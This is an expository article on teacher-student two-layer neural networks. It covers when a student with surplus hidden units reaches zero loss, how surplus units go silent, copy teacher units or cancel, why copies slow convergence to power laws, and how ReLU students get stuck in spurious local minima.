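# Whether a two-layer student network with more hidden units than its teacher reaches zero loss

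## What is a student with surplus hidden units, and is zero loss always available to it?

A two-layer neural network is one of the simplest models that can learn a non-linear function from examples. It takes in a list of $N$ numbers, $x$, and passes them to a row of hidden units. Hidden unit $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, forms a weighted sum of the inputs, and applies a non-linear function $g$, the activation function, to that sum. The network then multiplies each unit's activity by a readout weight $v_k$ and adds up the results:

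$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\,g(\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt N}.$$

The factor $\sqrt N$ only keeps the sum $\lambda_k$ at a moderate size when there are many inputs. The "two layers" are the two sets of weights, $w$ and $v$. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) recall in their review, *Neural networks*, that a network of this form with enough hidden units can approximate any smooth function as closely as one likes.

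The teacher-student setting uses two such networks. The teacher has $M$ hidden units, with fixed weight vectors $w^*_m$ and readouts $v^*_m$. Researchers feed it random inputs and record its outputs as labels. The student has the same form but $K$ hidden units, and it is trained from random weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The setting is useful because $M$ hidden units are certainly enough to imitate the teacher, whereas nobody knows how many it takes to classify photographs. If $K$ exceeds $M$, the student has $L=K-M$ surplus units.

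The inputs are usually Gaussian, with each component of $x$ drawn independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Much of the theory uses one of three activation functions.

- The erf activation, $g(z)=\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends.
- ReLU, $g(z)=\max(0,z)$, passes positive sums through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones.
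- The quadratic activation, $g(z)=z^2$, is the furthest from everyday practice but has the tidiest algebra. *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training* (2023) relies on the fact that the quadratic loss, although not convex (bowl-shaped) in the weight matrix $W$, is a convex function of the product $WW^\top$. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) also pairs a quadratic teacher with a quadratic student.

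Studies also differ in which student parameters they train. Many fix all the readouts at the same value, usually 1, and train only the first layer, a setup physicists call a soft committee machine. By contrast, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, also train the readouts and add a trainable bias (a constant offset) to every hidden unit and to the output.

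### What training minimises

The score is the population loss, half the squared difference between student and teacher averaged over all possible inputs:

$$\epsilon=\tfrac12\left\langle\big[f_{\text{student}}(x)-f_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big]^2\right\rangle_x .$$

Some sources call $\epsilon$ the generalisation error or the population risk. Because Gaussian inputs can land anywhere and both networks are continuous, $\epsilon=0$ means that the student and teacher agree on every input. Zero loss on a finite training set is a weaker guarantee, because the student can fit every example and still differ from the teacher on other inputs.

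Practitioners usually call a network overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. In the teacher-student literature, the word often means that the student has more hidden units than the teacher ($K>M$), and that is its meaning in what follows. A student with 784 inputs and 5 hidden units has 3,920 first-layer weights. If its teacher has 4 hidden units, it is overparameterised in the sense of $K>M$ even if it trains on ten million examples. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, prefer to compare the student with the teacher because they think counting parameters against samples is not well justified for non-linear functions. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, adopt the same definition and warn that it clashes with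 the practitioners' one.

Two training rules do most of the work in the theory. Gradient flow moves the weights continuously in the direction that lowers the population loss fastest, $\dot w_k=-\partial\epsilon/\partial w_k$. It is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the loss never rises along the way. It is also an idealisation, because each step needs an average over all inputs. Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD) makes do with one example at a time. It draws a fresh input, computes the error $\Delta$ (student output minus label), and updates

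$$w_k\;\leftarrow\;w_k-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\,v_k\,g'(\lambda_k)\,\Delta\,x ,$$

after which it discards the example for good. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Because no example ever comes back, the student cannot memorise a training set, and any error it keeps must have some other cause. Huang and colleagues show that online SGD follows gradient flow when the learning rate shrinks towards zero as the input dimension grows. At a constant learning rate the two rules differ, and with noisy labels the difference matters a good deal.

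Gradient flow stops at critical points, where the gradient is zero. A critical point may be a local minimum, where no nearby setting of the weights has a smaller loss, or a saddle, where some small change lowers the loss. A local minimum is spurious if a lower loss exists elsewhere. A training run that settles into a spurious local minimum stays there. Sandbrink and colleagues note that a run has a vanishingly small chance of ending exactly on a saddle, though it can stay near one for a long time.

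### Two constructions that reach zero loss

A student with $K\ge M$ and no restriction on its weights can always match the teacher exactly. It can contain copies of the teacher's $M$ units, with the other $L$ units contributing nothing to the output. Setting a surplus unit's readout to zero removes its contribution for any activation function. Setting its weight vector to zero also works for erf, ReLU and quadratic units, since $g(0)=0$ for all three. This second method works even when the readouts are fixed, provided that they equal the teacher's. It would fail for the logistic sigmoid, for which $g(0)=\tfrac12$.

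Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, use this zero-padding to conclude that the global minimum of the loss is always zero when $K\ge M$, so a local minimum is spurious exactly when its loss is positive. This test does not work for a student narrower than the teacher, because the student's lowest possible loss may be positive.

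The other construction, described in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021), splits one unit into several copies that share its weight vector and whose readouts add up to the original readout. A teacher unit with readout 1 can become two student units with readouts 0.3 and 0.7, or 2 and −1, without changing the function. The paper also describes groups of surplus units that share an arbitrary weight vector and have readouts summing to zero. With surplus units, a continuum of parameter settings therefore reaches zero loss. For example, the readouts can move continuously from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.4 and 0.6 without changing the output.

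With frozen readouts the splitting has to go through the weight vectors, and then the activation function decides whether it is possible.

- For ReLU, scaling a weight vector by a positive number scales the unit's output by the same number, so $w$ can split into $0.3w$ and $0.7w$.
- For quadratic units the squares of the factors must add to 1, as with $0.6w$ and $0.8w$.
- For erf units with readouts of 1, two units cannot share the job of one. Far from the origin every active unit outputs almost exactly 1 or −1, so two active units sum to 2, 0 or −2, and a single teacher unit needs 1 or −1.

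The same parity argument applies to wider networks. If an erf student has one more unit than its teacher and all readouts equal 1, the loss can reach zero only if at least one student unit outputs zero for every input. Two surplus units can instead cancel each other if their weight vectors are $u$ and $-u$, because erf is odd. ReLU units can cancel in less obvious ways, and *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) notes that a ReLU student at zero loss may contain a unit that does not point in the same direction as any teacher unit.

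### The loss in terms of overlaps

Checking whether a particular student has zero loss looks like a job in thousands of dimensions. Gaussian inputs make it much smaller. The input enters the loss only through the sums $\lambda_k=w_k\cdot x/\sqrt N$ in the student and $\rho_m=w^*_m\cdot x/\sqrt N$ in the teacher. These sums are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their covariances fix every average. The covariances are the overlaps:

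$$Q_{ik}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{N},\qquad R_{im}=\frac{w_i\cdot w^*_m}{N},\qquad T_{nm}=\frac{w^*_n\cdot w^*_m}{N}.$$

$Q$ compares student units with one another, $R$ compares them with teacher units, and $T$ compares teacher units with one another. The diagonal entry $Q_{ii}$ is the squared length of student unit $i$'s weight vector, scaled by $N$. For a student with two hidden units, a teacher with one, and 784 inputs, five numbers ($Q_{11}$, $Q_{22}$, $Q_{12}$, $R_{11}$ and $R_{21}$) replace 1,568 first-layer weights.

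This description dates from 1995 work by Biehl and Schwarze and by Saad and Solla. It is especially useful because it also applies while the student is learning. Under online SGD, the overlaps obey a closed set of differential equations. Goldt and colleagues proved that, for activations that are bounded and smooth enough, the actual trajectory deviates from their solution by order $1/\sqrt N$.

Expanding the square in the population loss leaves averages of products of two activities. For erf units each of these has a closed form,

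$$\langle g(a)\,g(b)\rangle=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\langle ab\rangle}{\sqrt{1+\langle a^2\rangle}\sqrt{1+\langle b^2\rangle}} .$$

(Goldt and colleagues' supplement prints this average without the 2. Two identical units with very long weight vectors settle the matter: their outputs are ±1, the average must be 1, and $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin 1=1$.) The loss that follows is the one that both Goldt and colleagues and Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, work with:

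$$\epsilon=\frac1\pi\Bigg[\sum_{i,k}v_iv_k\arcsin\frac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+Q_{kk}}}+\sum_{n,m}v^*_nv^*_m\arcsin\frac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}\sqrt{1+T_{mm}}}-2\sum_{i,m}v_iv^*_m\arcsin\frac{R_{im}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+T_{mm}}}\Bigg].$$

The sum over $Q$ is the size of the student's output. The sum over $T$ is the size of the teacher's output and never changes. The sum over $R$ lowers the loss as the two outputs agree more.

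The loss depends on the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ as well as on $R$, so two students whose units line up equally well with the teacher can have different losses. For a one-unit teacher, Mori and Mignacco write each student vector as a multiple of the teacher vector plus a leftover part at right angles to it. The errors from two student units tend to average out if their leftovers are uncorrelated, but add up if the leftovers point the same way. For a teacher vector of unit scaled length, $Q_{12}-R_{11}R_{21}$ measures how much the two leftovers point the same way.

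### One teacher unit, two student units

The smallest overparameterised case has $M=1$ and $K=2$. With erf units, every readout fixed at 1, and a teacher vector of unit scaled length ($T_{11}=1$), the teacher's term in the bracket is $\arcsin\tfrac12=\pi/6$.

Suppose one student unit equals the teacher unit and the other has zero weights. Then $Q_{11}=R_{11}=1$ and the other $Q$ and $R$ overlaps are 0. The student and teacher terms are each $\pi/6$, and the agreement term subtracts $2\times\pi/6$, so the loss is 0, as expected from zero-padding.

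Now let both student units equal the teacher unit. All four entries of $Q$ are 1 and both entries of $R$ are 1, so

$$\epsilon=\frac1\pi\left[4\cdot\frac\pi6+\frac\pi6-4\cdot\frac\pi6\right]=\frac16 .$$

Each unit is perfectly aligned with the teacher, but the loss is 1/6 because the student outputs exactly twice what it should. A student with both units at zero outputs zero and has the same loss.

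Halving the readouts to $v_1=v_2=\tfrac12$ brings the loss back to 0, because the student's term falls to $\pi/6$ and the agreement term to $2\times\pi/6$. A student can use this splitting construction if its readouts are trainable, but if they are fixed at 1, it has to make one of its units output zero instead.

Such a student could also partly compensate by shortening both vectors. Mori and Mignacco give a formula for the plateau on which all student units are equivalent. Without dropout, and with $M=1$ and $K=2$, it gives both vectors about 0.39 of the length of the teacher's, with a loss of about 0.0044. This is the lowest loss that two identical units can reach. The student's output is close to the teacher's near the origin, where both curves are nearly straight, but it levels off at 2, while the teacher's levels off at 1.

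The point is a saddle. If one unit grows slightly and the other shrinks by the same amount, the loss falls, and the descending path leads towards one full-length unit and one with zero output. Gradient flow can follow this path only if the units differ at the start. Şimşek and colleagues prove that two units with identical weights stay identical under gradient flow, so a student that began with two equal units would remain at 0.0044 or above. Random starting weights avoid this, which is one reason for using them.

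### Four ways of falling short

So a proof of a couple of lines shows that an unconstrained student has a zero-loss setting, but training may not reach it. Sandbrink and colleagues base their study on this gap between the functions a network can express and those it can learn. Şimşek and colleagues trained a student with 5 hidden units on a teacher with 4, from 50 random starts, and only a fraction of the runs found zero loss. With 45 hidden units, all of them did. Four different things can go wrong, and an error that is permanent under one training rule may disappear under another.

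Even when some choice of weights gives the student zero loss, training may not find it, because the student can get stuck in a spurious local minimum, which gradient flow cannot leave. Extra units turn some of these minima into saddles, but not all. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a ReLU teacher with three hidden units for which spurious local minima remain at every student width from three upwards.

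A student may also approach zero loss so slowly that a finite run never seems to reach it. Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2020 that a ReLU student with a single unit learns a one-unit teacher exponentially fast. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, prove that with two or more student units the loss falls only as $t^{-3}$, where $t$ is training time. Sandbrink and colleagues count a run as successful once its loss drops below $10^{-18}$. Ignoring constants, $e^{-t}$ reaches that threshold by $t\approx 41$, while $t^{-3}$ needs $t$ of about a million. Someone who stopped both runs at $t=1000$ could easily think the slower one was stuck at a positive loss, when it was still converging to zero.

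In other cases, a constraint on the weights makes zero loss impossible for the student under any training rule. Fixing the length of every weight vector can do this, because it rules out silent units. Fixing the readouts can too, even at values that look harmless. Suppose the networks use erf units, the teacher has two units with different directions and readouts of ½, and the student has three units with readouts fixed at ⅓. Far from the origin, the teacher outputs 1, 0 or −1 depending on the direction. The student's possible outputs there are ±1 and ±⅓ with three active units, 0 and ±⅔ with two, and ±⅓ with one. No number of active units gives both 1 and 0, so the student cannot represent the teacher even though it has more hidden units.

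Finally, noisy labels can move a student away from zero loss after it gets there. Suppose each label is the teacher's output plus a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The population loss still compares the student with the noiseless teacher, so the same weights give zero loss. The noise's average push on the weights is zero, but online SGD updates on one example at a time. When the student matches the teacher, the error $\Delta$ is pure noise, so with a constant learning rate each new example moves the weights away again.

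In the example with $M=1$ and $K=2$, a surplus unit with squared scaled length $q$, orthogonal to the teacher, adds $\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\tfrac{q}{1+q}$ to the loss, or roughly $q/\pi$ when $q$ is small. Goldt and colleagues find that erf students with readouts of 1 approach zero loss when the labels are clean, but end at a nearby point with positive loss when the labels are slightly noisy. Lowering the learning rate reduces that loss but requires longer training and more examples.

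## What do surplus units do when the student fits the teacher, and how fast does it get there?

When the labels carry no noise, a student at zero loss matches the teacher's output despite having $L$ surplus units. A surplus unit can stop contributing to the output because its weight vector or its readout shrinks to zero. It can copy a teacher unit and share that unit's contribution to the output with another student unit. Or it can stay active while other units cancel its contribution. Convergence can remain exponential when the surplus units stop contributing, but copies usually slow it to a power of the training time.

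### Silence and copying belong to one connected set

Şimşek and colleagues start from a student with the same number of hidden units, $M$, as its teacher. They assume that no narrower network can match the teacher and that only one set of $M$ units can. The student then has $M!$ zero-loss settings (24 when $M=4$), one for each way to pair its units with the teacher's. These settings are isolated points, but if the student's readouts are trainable, adding one hidden unit joins them all into one connected set.

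A student that fits the teacher and has a surplus unit can reorder its hidden units while the loss stays at zero. Suppose student unit A matches a teacher unit and unit B has a readout of zero. B's weight vector can turn until it equals A's without changing the output, because B contributes nothing to it. A's readout can then be transferred gradually to B, with the sum of the two held constant. Once A's readout reaches zero, its weight vector can turn towards that of another unit. Enough of these exchanges will produce any order of the units.

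The connected set consists of flat pieces that meet one another. A three-unit student of a two-unit teacher has 12 pieces. A four-unit student of a three-unit teacher has 60. In 24 of these, one unit has a readout of zero, and in the other 36, two units share a weight vector.

Şimşek and colleagues also prove that these pieces contain every zero-loss setting if the activation function is smooth, is non-zero at zero, and has infinitely many non-zero derivatives of both even and odd order there. This condition rules out activation functions with symmetries of their own. Erf fails it because it is odd, and ReLU fails because it has a corner. The logistic sigmoid also fails.

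In one experiment, 50 students with 10 hidden units each were trained on a teacher with 4, using an activation function that meets the condition, the sum of a sigmoid and a smoothed ReLU. All 50 reached a loss below $10^{-16}$. Of the 500 trained units, 34 had a readout of zero, and another 54 formed pairs with the same weight vector and readouts that summed to zero. The rest were copies of teacher units or members of larger cancelling groups. So with free readouts, the same training procedure can produce silent units, copies and cancelling groups.

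### Cancellation between ReLU units

ReLU units can also cancel in a way that those flat pieces do not include, thanks to the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z .$$

For every $z$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. If $z$ is positive, the first term is $z$ and the second is zero. If $z$ is negative, the first term is zero and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=-z$, so the difference is again $z$. Flipping the sign of a unit's weight vector therefore changes its output only by a linear function of the input, and the linear functions from several units can sum to zero.

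*A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, by Mo Zhou, Rong Ge and Chi Jin, has an example. Take a ReLU teacher whose weight vectors sum to zero, and a student of the same width whose vectors are the teacher's with every sign reversed. With $\rho_m$ for the weighted sum in teacher unit $m$, as before,

$$f_{\text{student}}-f_{\text{teacher}}=\sum_m\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(-\rho_m)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\rho_m)\big]=-\sum_m\rho_m=0 .$$

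The last step holds because the $\rho_m$ add up to the product of $x$ with the sum of the teacher vectors, and that sum is zero. For example, three teacher vectors of equal length, 120° apart in a plane, sum to zero. Each of the student's three vectors then lies midway between two teacher vectors, 60° from each. This student gives the right output for every input, but someone who judged it only by its alignment with the teacher would conclude that it had learned nothing.

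The example has no surplus units, but it extends to a student with twice the teacher's width. Half of the student units get the vectors $\alpha w^*_m$ and the other half get $-(1-\alpha)w^*_m$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. By the same identity, the student's output equals the teacher's minus $(1-\alpha)\sum_m\rho_m$, and this sum is again zero. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, half of the student's units point in the same directions as the teacher units and half point in the opposite directions.

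If all the readouts are positive, a student can reach zero loss with active units pointing opposite teacher vectors only for special teachers. A ReLU unit's output has a crease where its weighted sum changes sign, and creases from units with positive readouts cannot cancel one another. At zero loss, every active student unit must therefore point along a teacher vector or directly opposite one. The opposite units leave linear terms that must also cancel, which requires $\sum_m\beta_m w^*_m=0$ for some coefficients $\beta_m$ between 0 and 1, not all zero. Teacher vectors at right angles to one another never satisfy this condition, so they rule out active opposite units at zero loss.

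Zhou, Ge and Jin avoid the problem by replacing ReLU with the absolute value $|z|$, which is the same for $z$ and $-z$. They also require non-negative readouts, because two units with the same vector and opposite readouts cancel under any activation function. Under these conditions, they prove that every student unit at zero loss lies along the line of some teacher unit.

### Fixed readouts can leave only one option

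In the classic soft committee machine, the weight vectors of surplus student units decay to zero, according to the account of Saad and Solla's 1995 result in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (Richert, Worschech and Rosenow, 2021). Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* solved the online learning dynamics for any number of student units $K$ and teacher units $M$. Training first stalls on a plateau, where every student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit. Small differences between the units then grow until $M$ student units have each specialised in one teacher unit, leaving $K-M$ surplus units.

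Erf units with readouts of 1 cannot jointly reproduce a single teacher unit, so the student has few ways to fit the teacher. If there is only one surplus unit, its output also falls to zero quickly, because its weight vector $u$ decays exponentially near zero loss. A small $u$ adds an error proportional to $u\cdot x$, which small errors in the other units cannot cancel. The loss is therefore quadratic in $u$, and its gradient is proportional to $u$.

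Two surplus units can instead end up as a cancelling pair, $u$ and $-u$, of any length. The loss then does not push them towards zero.

Richert and colleagues changed the readouts and got the opposite outcome. Their teacher's readouts are $1/\sqrt M$ and their student's are $\sqrt M/K$, so each student readout is $M/K$ times a teacher readout. If $K/M$ is a whole number, $K/M$ student units can copy each teacher unit, and their readouts add up to that unit's readout. With $M=2$ and $K=4$, two student units copy each teacher unit, and each produces half of that unit's output.

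With this rescaling, a silent unit would prevent the student from matching the teacher. Richert and colleagues use teacher vectors at right angles, so for some inputs far from the origin, all teacher units output almost exactly 1 and the teacher's output is close to $\sqrt M$. The student can match that only if all $K$ of its units also output almost exactly 1, since $K\cdot\sqrt M/K=\sqrt M$. Training drives all the student units to copy teacher units. In the simulation with four student units, the first two end up aligned with one teacher unit and the other two with the other. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, use the same rescaling for 10-unit students with 2-unit teachers and 25-unit students with 5-unit teachers, and they also describe training as leading to groups of copies.

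Extra units still cost time in the rescaled student, because the plateau lasts in proportion to $K$. Each unit's gradient carries a factor of its own readout, and that readout shrinks as $1/K$. This delay is easy to remove: when Richert and colleagues scale up the learning rate in proportion to $K$, the curves for different widths coincide. The height of the plateau does not depend on $K$ at all. It is

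$$\epsilon_{\text{plateau}}=\frac16-\frac M\pi\arcsin\frac1{2M},$$

which gives about 0.0058 for a two-unit teacher and approaches 0.0075 for very wide ones.

When ReLU units have readouts of 1, several student units can split a teacher unit's weight vector among them, or one can match it alone while the surplus units have zero weights. Xu and Du prove that all the student units share the vector when the teacher has one unit and the random starting weights are very small. Late in training, the length of each student unit's weight vector stays between $1/(4K)$ and $4/K$ of the teacher's, so none shrinks to zero.

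### Starting scales can decide between sharing and pruning

When both layers learn, the sizes of the starting weights can determine which student units end up fitting the teacher. Multiplying a ReLU unit's readout by 10 and dividing its weight vector by 10 leaves its output the same for every input. This rescaling still changes how the network learns, because gradient flow updates the readout and the weight vector separately.

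Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, uses the fact that gradient flow never changes a unit's imbalance,

$$\delta_k=v_k^2-\lVert w_k\rVert^2 .$$

Wang's theorem has fairly narrow conditions. The inputs are Gaussian, and the teacher is a single ReLU unit with a weight vector of length 1 and a readout of 1. The $K$ student units start as duplicates, with a shared direction at most 60° from the teacher's and a coefficient of $v_k\lVert w_k\rVert=1/K$ each. Training follows gradient flow on the population loss.

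If all the units have the same imbalance, they remain identical. They turn towards the teacher together, and each keeps $1/K$ of the output. In a second student, one unit has imbalance $+D$, which means a large readout and a short weight vector, and the others have $-D$. If $D$ is above a threshold that depends on $K$, the $+D$ unit ends up with the teacher's direction and a coefficient of 1, and every other coefficient goes to zero. The two students compute the same function as each other both at the start and at the end of training.

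The favoured unit wins because its direction changes faster. A unit's direction changes at a rate proportional to $v_k/\lVert w_k\rVert$, whereas its coefficient changes at a rate proportional to $v_k^2+\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, which is the same for $+D$ and $-D$. In Wang's main illustration, with $K=8$ and $D=32$, the ratio $v_k/\lVert w_k\rVert$ starts at about 256 for the favoured unit and 1/256 for the other seven, so the same error initially turns the favoured unit about 65,000 times as fast as the others.

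By the time the favoured unit lines up with the teacher, the others have hardly moved. This alignment removes the error that would have kept turning them, and Wang proves that they turn by a total of at most order $1/D^2$ from then on. Since they still point in the wrong direction, the loss can only go to zero if their readout coefficients do. With $D=32$, their weight vectors approach a length of $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ while those coefficients go to zero, so the first layer alone does not show that these units stop contributing to the output.

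Ordinary random starts do not give exact duplicates with one large positive imbalance and $K-1$ large negative ones, but Wang extends the theorem to starts close to that arrangement. Wang also extends the duplicate-start result to gradient descent with small steps. Experiments with two teacher units tested starts further from the arrangement, with eight student units beginning in different directions. When Wang moved the positive imbalances from units 1 and 4 to units 2 and 3, units 2 and 3 learned the two teacher units in all 20 random seeds. But when both units with positive imbalances began nearer the same teacher unit, other student units sometimes continued to fit part of the second teacher unit. So scale gives a unit an advantage, but the starting directions also affect which units learn the teacher.

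### Why copies slow the student down

A student as wide as its teacher normally converges exponentially once its units have specialised. If its weight vectors are off by a small amount $a$, the output error is proportional to $a$ and the loss to $a^2$. The gradient is then proportional to $a$, so $a$ shrinks by the same fraction in each unit of time.

Two copies of a unit can be wrong in a way that hardly shows in the output. Take two erf units with readouts of ½ and weight vectors $w^*+\delta$ and $w^*-\delta$, where $w^*$ is the teacher vector. Write $\rho$ for the teacher's weighted sum and $d=\delta\cdot x/\sqrt N$. Then

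$$\tfrac12 g(\rho+d)+\tfrac12 g(\rho-d)=g(\rho)+\tfrac12 g''(\rho)\,d^2+\dots$$

The first-order terms cancel because one copy overshoots by as much as the other undershoots. The remaining error is of order $a^2$, where $a$ is the scaled length of $\delta$, so the loss is of order $a^4$.

The closed-form loss for erf units shows how large the effect is. Suppose the teacher vector has scaled length 1 and $\delta$ is perpendicular to it with scaled length 0.1. If both copies are off by $+\delta$, the loss is about 0.0018. If one is off by $+\delta$ and the other by $-\delta$, each weight vector is just as wrong, but the loss is about 0.0000045, or 400 times smaller.

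Gradient flow is slow in the second case because the gradient is tiny when $a$ is small. The slope of $a^4$ is proportional to $a^3$, so $\dot a=-c\,a^3$ for some constant $c$, and $a$ shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$. The loss $\epsilon$ therefore falls as $t^{-2}$.

### Two teacher units and four student units

Richert and colleagues worked this out for their rescaled erf networks with $M=2$ and $K=4$, to lowest order in the learning rate, where online SGD follows gradient flow. They consider the end of training, when units 1 and 2 are close to the first teacher vector:

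$$w_1=(1+a_1)w^*_1+a_2w^*_2,\qquad w_2=(1+a_3)w^*_1+a_4w^*_2 .$$

Units 3 and 4 have the same form with the two teacher vectors swapped, so four small numbers describe the whole student, and all four are zero when the loss is zero.

Keeping only the terms of the learning equations that are linear in $a_1,\dots,a_4$ gives a 4 × 4 matrix. Each eigenvalue is the rate at which one combination of the four numbers grows or shrinks. Two are negative, about −0.011 and −0.111 times the learning rate, so two combinations decay exponentially. The other two eigenvalues are exactly zero.

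The combinations with zero eigenvalues are those in which $a_3=-a_1$ or $a_4=-a_2$, meaning that two copies of the same teacher unit move in opposite directions, either along the teacher vector they copy or along the other one. Physicists call these soft modes because, to first order, nothing pushes them back to zero.

Richert and colleagues expand the equations to third order, where a push does appear, and find that the soft modes shrink as $t^{-1/2}$. The squares of the soft modes drive the other two combinations, which eventually stop decaying exponentially and shrink as $1/t$. These combinations shift the average position of each pair of copies, which can cancel only part of the second-order error. With these amplitudes, the loss falls as $t^{-2}$.

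The calculation assumes that the student vectors stay in the plane of the two teacher vectors and that the two pairs mirror each other. Simulations of the full overlap equations without those assumptions show the same power law. After specialisation, the loss falls exponentially for a while, then as $t^{-2}$. With $K=M=2$, the loss keeps falling exponentially.

Ignoring constants, a student whose loss falls as $t^{-2}$ would need $t$ of about a billion to reach Sandbrink and colleagues' threshold of $10^{-18}$. On a log-log plot of loss against time, such a run is a straight line with slope −2, whereas a run stuck in a spurious local minimum levels off.

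### ReLU copies: time to the power −3

ReLU copies are slow for the same reason, but the exponent is different. Take a one-unit teacher and two student units with readouts of 1 and vectors $\tfrac12w^*+\delta$ and $\tfrac12w^*-\delta$. For most inputs, the teacher unit and both student units are either all on or all off, so the $\delta$ terms cancel and the student's output is exactly right. Errors arise only in the thin wedge of inputs where one student unit is on and the other is off.

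If each student vector makes a small angle $\theta$ with the teacher's, the wedge contains a share of the inputs proportional to $\theta$, and the squared error inside it is of order $\theta^2$, so the loss is of order $\theta^3$. Zhou, Ge and Jin prove the same scaling for absolute-value units and contrast it with the loss for a single student unit, which is of order $\theta^2$. A loss of order $\theta^3$ has a slope of order $\theta^2$, so $\theta$ shrinks as $1/t$ over training time $t$, and the loss shrinks as $t^{-3}$.

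Both results follow one rule. If the loss grows as $a^p$ along the softest direction, with $p>2$, gradient flow gives

$$a\propto t^{-1/(p-2)},\qquad \epsilon\propto t^{-p/(p-2)} .$$

Erf copies have $p=4$ and ReLU copies have $p=3$. The convergence exponent grows without limit as $p$ approaches 2, where convergence becomes exponential. The corner in ReLU therefore speeds up the final stage of convergence slightly, because small disagreements between copies raise the loss more. Quadratic units have $p=4$ even without copies, because the output of a unit near zero is already second order in its weights.

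The wedge argument covers one symmetrical arrangement, but Xu and Du's $t^{-3}$ law also holds for random starts. Under gradient descent from small random weights, the loss falls to zero at least as fast as a constant times $t^{-3}$, and under gradient flow it falls no faster than order $t^{-3}$.

In many dimensions, random starting vectors are nearly at right angles to the teacher vector. Xu and Du's proof of the upper bound requires only that each angle be between 60° and 120°, and it divides training into three phases. In the first phase, the units turn towards the teacher while they are still very short. In the second, they grow together, and the missing part of the output shrinks exponentially until the small remaining angles start to matter. The $t^{-3}$ decay occurs in the third phase.

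To prove the lower bound, Xu and Du take the component of each student vector perpendicular to the teacher vector and sum the distances between these components over all pairs of units. They show that this sum shrinks no faster than $1/t$ and that the loss is at least proportional to the cube of this sum. The bound doesn't apply to a student with one unit, because it has no pairs.

Two special starting points also avoid the slow convergence. If all the student vectors start equal, they stay equal and behave like a single unit. If they all point exactly along the teacher vector, they have no component perpendicular to it. Both cases give exponential convergence, but random Gaussian weights produce either one with probability zero. The differences between units that let them specialise therefore also slow the final stage of convergence.

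The upper and lower bounds both require the scale of the starting weights to be below a constant times $K^{-4226}$, which is far smaller than anyone would use. For two student units that factor is about $10^{-1272}$, while the smallest positive number in double-precision arithmetic is about $10^{-324}$. This requirement looks like an artefact of the proof, since Xu and Du's simulations used a scale of 0.1 and showed the same drift towards $t^{-3}$ at every width they tried above one.

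### When extra width does not slow the student

Training the readouts can remove the slow phase of convergence. In Wang's student where one unit ends up fitting the teacher, the loss decays exponentially after a short initial period of order $1/D$, because by then only that unit still contributes. Wang's student whose units share the fit also converges exponentially, because its units start and stay identical. Surplus width therefore slows convergence only when at least two active copies point in slightly different directions.

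Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, report that wider networks converge faster in experiments that include teacher-student networks, image-recognition networks and Transformers. At a minimum, the curvature of the loss is given by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Splitting a unit into copies rescales the non-zero eigenvalues, and a suitable split can bring them closer together, which helps gradient descent because one step size then suits all the curved directions. They also prove that, once a network is wide enough, further width makes it more likely to start close to a global minimum.

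That does not contradict the power laws, because the theory of Sareen and colleagues covers the curved directions and the distance to a minimum, whereas the power laws come from flat directions, which splitting always adds. For a three-unit student of a two-unit teacher, they find two additional flat directions, and their predictions for the other eigenvalues are accurate to within 0.2%.

A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian means only that the loss does not change at second order. When a smooth unit with $N$ inputs and a trainable readout splits into two copies, the student gains $N+1$ zero eigenvalues. One corresponds to shifting readout weight from one copy to the other, which leaves the output exactly unchanged and so does not slow training. The other $N$ correspond to moving the two input weight vectors in opposite directions. These are generally soft modes, along which the loss rises very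 slowly. A wide student may therefore take longer than a narrow one to get from a small loss to $10^{-18}$, even if it reaches the small loss sooner.

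## Why do ReLU students get stuck above zero loss, and how much do one or two extra units help?

The power laws for slow convergence describe runs that approach zero loss. Many ReLU runs instead settle in a spurious local minimum with a loss of a few hundredths. This is common when the student has as many units as its teacher. For teachers of up to about 20 units, one extra unit makes this much rarer, and two nearly eliminate it.

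In all the results below, the units are ReLUs with readouts fixed at 1, the inputs are Gaussian, and training uses gradient flow or small-step gradient descent on the population loss. The teacher vectors are orthogonal and have the same length, which is the unit of length throughout.

### Traps at equal width

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that spurious local minima exist when the student and teacher have equal width, for every width from $K=M=6$ to $K=M=20$. They had no formula for the weights at which the gradient vanishes, so they used gradient descent to find candidates and then a computer-assisted proof to show that a true local minimum lies close to each one.

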